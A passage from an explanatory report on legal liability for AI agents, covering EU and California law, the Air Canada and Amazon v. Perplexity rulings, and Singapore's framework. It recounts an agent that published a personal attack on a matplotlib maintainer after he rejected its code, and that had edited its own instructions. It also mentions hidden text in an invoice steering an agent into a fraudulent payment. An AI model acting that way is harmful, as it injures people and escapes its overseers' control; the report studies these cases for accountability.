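Most of the demanding duties apply to high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness. Paying invoices isn't one of them. But under Article 25, anyone who repurposes a system for a high-risk use becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties for that use. A buyer who adapts the invoice assistant to rank job applicants would be in this position. The original developer must then help by providing information, unless they had clearly ruled out turning the system into a high-risk one. Anyone who puts their own name on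 a high-risk system, or changes it substantially, also becomes its provider.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until no later than December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, and August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Firms should check the amended text before relying on either date.

### California's limit on blaming the AI

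California's Assembly Bill 316 has applied since January 1, 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. If a Californian firm sued over the €450, the developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that the assistant chose the account on its own.

The law rules out a bad excuse, but it doesn't make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it, or share the blame with someone else. For example, the developer could point out that the buyer had disabled the check on new accounts. The court would then have to decide the dispute between them.

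### What courts have decided

Air Canada tried a version of that excuse in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The chatbot on its website had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the lower bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It argued, among other things, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

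The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this argument and found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. It reasoned that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one page more than another. It awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. But this chatbot only gave information, and a firm would find it even harder to deny responsibility for an agent that spends money in its name.

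The most recent major decision on agents is the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, issued on August 4, 2026. It is the first ruling by a US federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users may access online platforms, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an agent that can shop for its user. The browser runs on the user's computer, takes screenshots of Amazon's pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Amazon had told Perplexity that its agents weren't welcome. Amazon could have blocked the browser if it had identified itself as running an agent, but Perplexity didn't have it do so. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.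 A lower court temporarily banned the agent from Amazon's store in March 2026.

The appeals court lifted the ban. The federal law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read this as a person, so the agent couldn't have accessed Amazon in the law's sense. They concluded that the user accessed Amazon, using the agent as a tool. Perplexity's servers sent instructions but didn't communicate directly with Amazon's. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminals for helping Perplexity.

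Two weeks later, Konnath's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* (2026) reported that Amazon had asked the full court to reconsider. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The Ninth Circuit decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these facts and under these two laws, so the ruling does not establish a general rule that users answer for their agents. The court explicitly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the agent's actions on other grounds, such as negligence. Amazon can still restrict agents through its contract with its customers.

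The stage of release could also matter. Comet's agent works through a browser on the user's machine. At the public stage, the invoice assistant might log in to a supplier's website directly from the operator's server, which would make it easier to argue that the operator accessed the site. The judges said they weren't deciding what would happen if a company had that kind of control.

### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

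None of these rules help a victim who can't find out whose agent caused the harm. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, closed the submission. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him and told him that his "prejudice" was hurting the project (Willison, 2026). It later published an apology but kept submitting code to other projects.

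Shambaugh used public GitHub activity data to investigate the agent, as he describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on his blog, The Shamblog. The agent's account was active for 59 hours without a break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours into that period. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but it doesn't show whether a person had ordered the attack. Shambaugh asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if they wished, and to prove the agent was theirs by posting a unique key from one of its accounts.

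Six days after the attack, someone came forward in a statement on the agent's blog, but they have never given a name. The post shows only that they had access to the blog. According to the AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* entry, neither the operator nor the model had been identified.

According to a later post on The Shamblog, the operator called the project a social experiment. They ran OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and switched between several companies' models so that no single provider could see everything it did. Most of their messages to the agent were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its work, they usually answered something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

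The agent's personality file included instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down", but also not to "be an asshole". It contained no instruction to attack anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. One of his clues is that the operator's statement used curly apostrophes while the agent's posts used straight ones. His estimate is careful, but it relies partly on the account of an anonymous operator who had a reason to play down their role, and no outsider has seen the full logs. Willison also thought the agent could have done this alone, but noted that an operator could easily have prompted it to.

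The operator's responsibility doesn't depend much on which version is true. Someone who orders an attack is plainly to blame for it, but an operator who lets an agent publish about real people without reading what it writes, and leaves it running for six days after it has attacked one of them, has at least been careless.

But Shambaugh had nobody to hold responsible. He could have asked a court to make GitHub hand over the account's details, which would have taken time and money and might have led only to a throwaway email address. By contrast, everyone knew whom to complain to when the news site Ars Technica covered the story using quotes that an AI had invented and attributed to him. The site withdrew the article, and its reporter apologised and took responsibility.

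### Records that make attribution possible

Shambaugh argues for rules that would identify AI agents, make their operators liable and let victims trace them, and for requiring platforms to enforce those rules. Answering every question about the false bill would require several separate records.

| Question | Record | Who should keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Whose agent is it? | The operator's verified identity, linked to the agent's accounts | The host or platform |
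| Who asked for the payment? | The user's login, the request and any approval | The operator |
| What influenced the agent? | The fraudster's email, and the notes and skills the agent had loaded | The operator |
| Who changed its behaviour? | Dated versions of the instructions, memory and settings, with the author of each change | The operator, where the agent can't edit them |
| Which model produced the action? | The model's version and the number of the request | The operator and the model provider |
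| What happened outside? | The payment and the sent email | The bank and the mail provider |

The fourth record would have settled much of the argument about MJ Rathbun by showing whether the operator or the agent wrote the combative lines. In the false bill case, it could show that a colleague had disabled the check on new accounts the week before. That would weaken the firm's claim against the developer and help the developer show that the product was safe as delivered.

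Missing records can also decide a case. Under the European Union's directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it lacks a logging function that the law requires, or if the manufacturer fails to hand over evidence the court has ordered. When a case is too technical for the injured person to prove, they may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. They don't have to explain how the model works. Good logs therefore help a developer defend itself.

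A platform could protect operators who need to stay anonymous by letting their agents use invented names in public. It would keep a private record of each operator's identity and disclose it only on a valid legal request. This wouldn't cover an agent that runs an open model on its owner's computer and needs no account anywhere. But an agent that spends money, sends email or publishes code usually needs an account with some company, which can check who is behind it.

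### Who should pay

Existing law leaves much for courts to decide. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer et al., 2024), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists questions likely to cause disputes, including whether an agent can have a legal "state of mind", how industry standards should count in judging negligence, and how far the law on human agents applies to software. Most proposals place the main responsibility on the user, the developer, or whoever can best prevent the harm.

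The case for holding the user responsible is that they choose the task, lend the agent their credentials and gain from its work. If they didn't have to pay for the damage the agent causes, they would have less reason to supervise it. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun, for example, chose to let it reply without asking. This argument is strongest at the local stage, where the user controls nearly everything.

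The case for holding users responsible is weaker when they can't see the danger. Even the professional testers in Anthropic's study mostly approved dangerous commands, so an ordinary bookkeeper can't be expected to spot hidden text in a bill. Many individuals also couldn't afford to compensate a victim.

Developers know the design, can fix a fault in every copy at once, and can spread the cost of accidents through the price or insurance. Strict liability also spares victims from proving what went wrong inside a company they can't inspect. These are good reasons for the EU's approach to defective products. But a developer can't watch thousands of copies or control which skills buyers add. Unlimited liability could also drive out volunteers and small firms and leave the market to companies that can afford lawyers. That is a reason to exempt free software that nobody sells.

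The third position comes from the economic study of law, where the party who can prevent a harm most cheaply is the "least-cost avoider". Suppose 2,000 firms each make 500 payments a year, and checking a payment by hand costs €1. Checking them all costs €1 million a year. If the developer instead spends €20,000 on a tool that pays only confirmed accounts, each firm needs to phone only its ten suppliers with new account numbers, at €5 a call. The total falls to €120,000 in the first year. (All these numbers are invented.)

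The example also shows the difficulty with this position. Only the developer can build the tool into every copy, but only the firm can phone its suppliers, so each is best placed to prevent a different mistake. After an accident, each can blame the other while the electrician waits for her money. There may also be nobody in a position to act, since Reid and colleagues found that some risks from agents dealing with one another fall to no existing actor.

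A sensible compromise is for the firm in whose name the agent acted to compensate injured outsiders first, since they can identify the firm and it chose to use the agent. The firm can then recover the money from whoever failed in a specific duty, such as a developer who left a known flaw unfixed or a store that ignored reports about a skill. Contracts should set out those duties and the records each side must keep. When a private person runs the agent on a laptop, insurance may be the only way to make sure there is money to pay victims.

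### What Singapore's framework asks of each party

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, similarly gives different people different tasks. It is voluntary and creates no new right to compensation, but it states that organisations remain accountable for what their agents do.

- Organisations that use agents should decide whether a task suits an agent at all, then limit its tools, data and freedom to act. They should name the people responsible for it and choose the points where a person has to approve an action. They should also check that this approval still works in practice, since people come to trust automation too much.
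- Technical teams should give each agent an identity that links it to a responsible person or department. They should test whole tasks as well as individual tool calls, release the agent gradually and monitor it afterwards.
- Outside suppliers, including model developers and companies that provide tools, should agree with the organisation on who is responsible for what. Contracts can cover matters such as security and data protection.
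- The people who use the agent should know what it may do, what data it can reach and whom to contact when it goes wrong. Staff who work with it need training, and should keep enough of their own skills to notice its mistakes.

For the invoice assistant, the firm would name one person who answers for payments, which would give the electrician someone to call. It would also require approval for every new account number, whatever the amount, which would probably have stopped the €450 payment. The contract would require the developer to report known flaws.

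The framework fits the shared and public stages best, where an organisation can divide the work among its staff and suppliers. It is much less useful at the local stage. MJ Rathbun's operator had no management, technical team or supplier contract, and a voluntary guide for organisations would have given the operator no reason to come forward.
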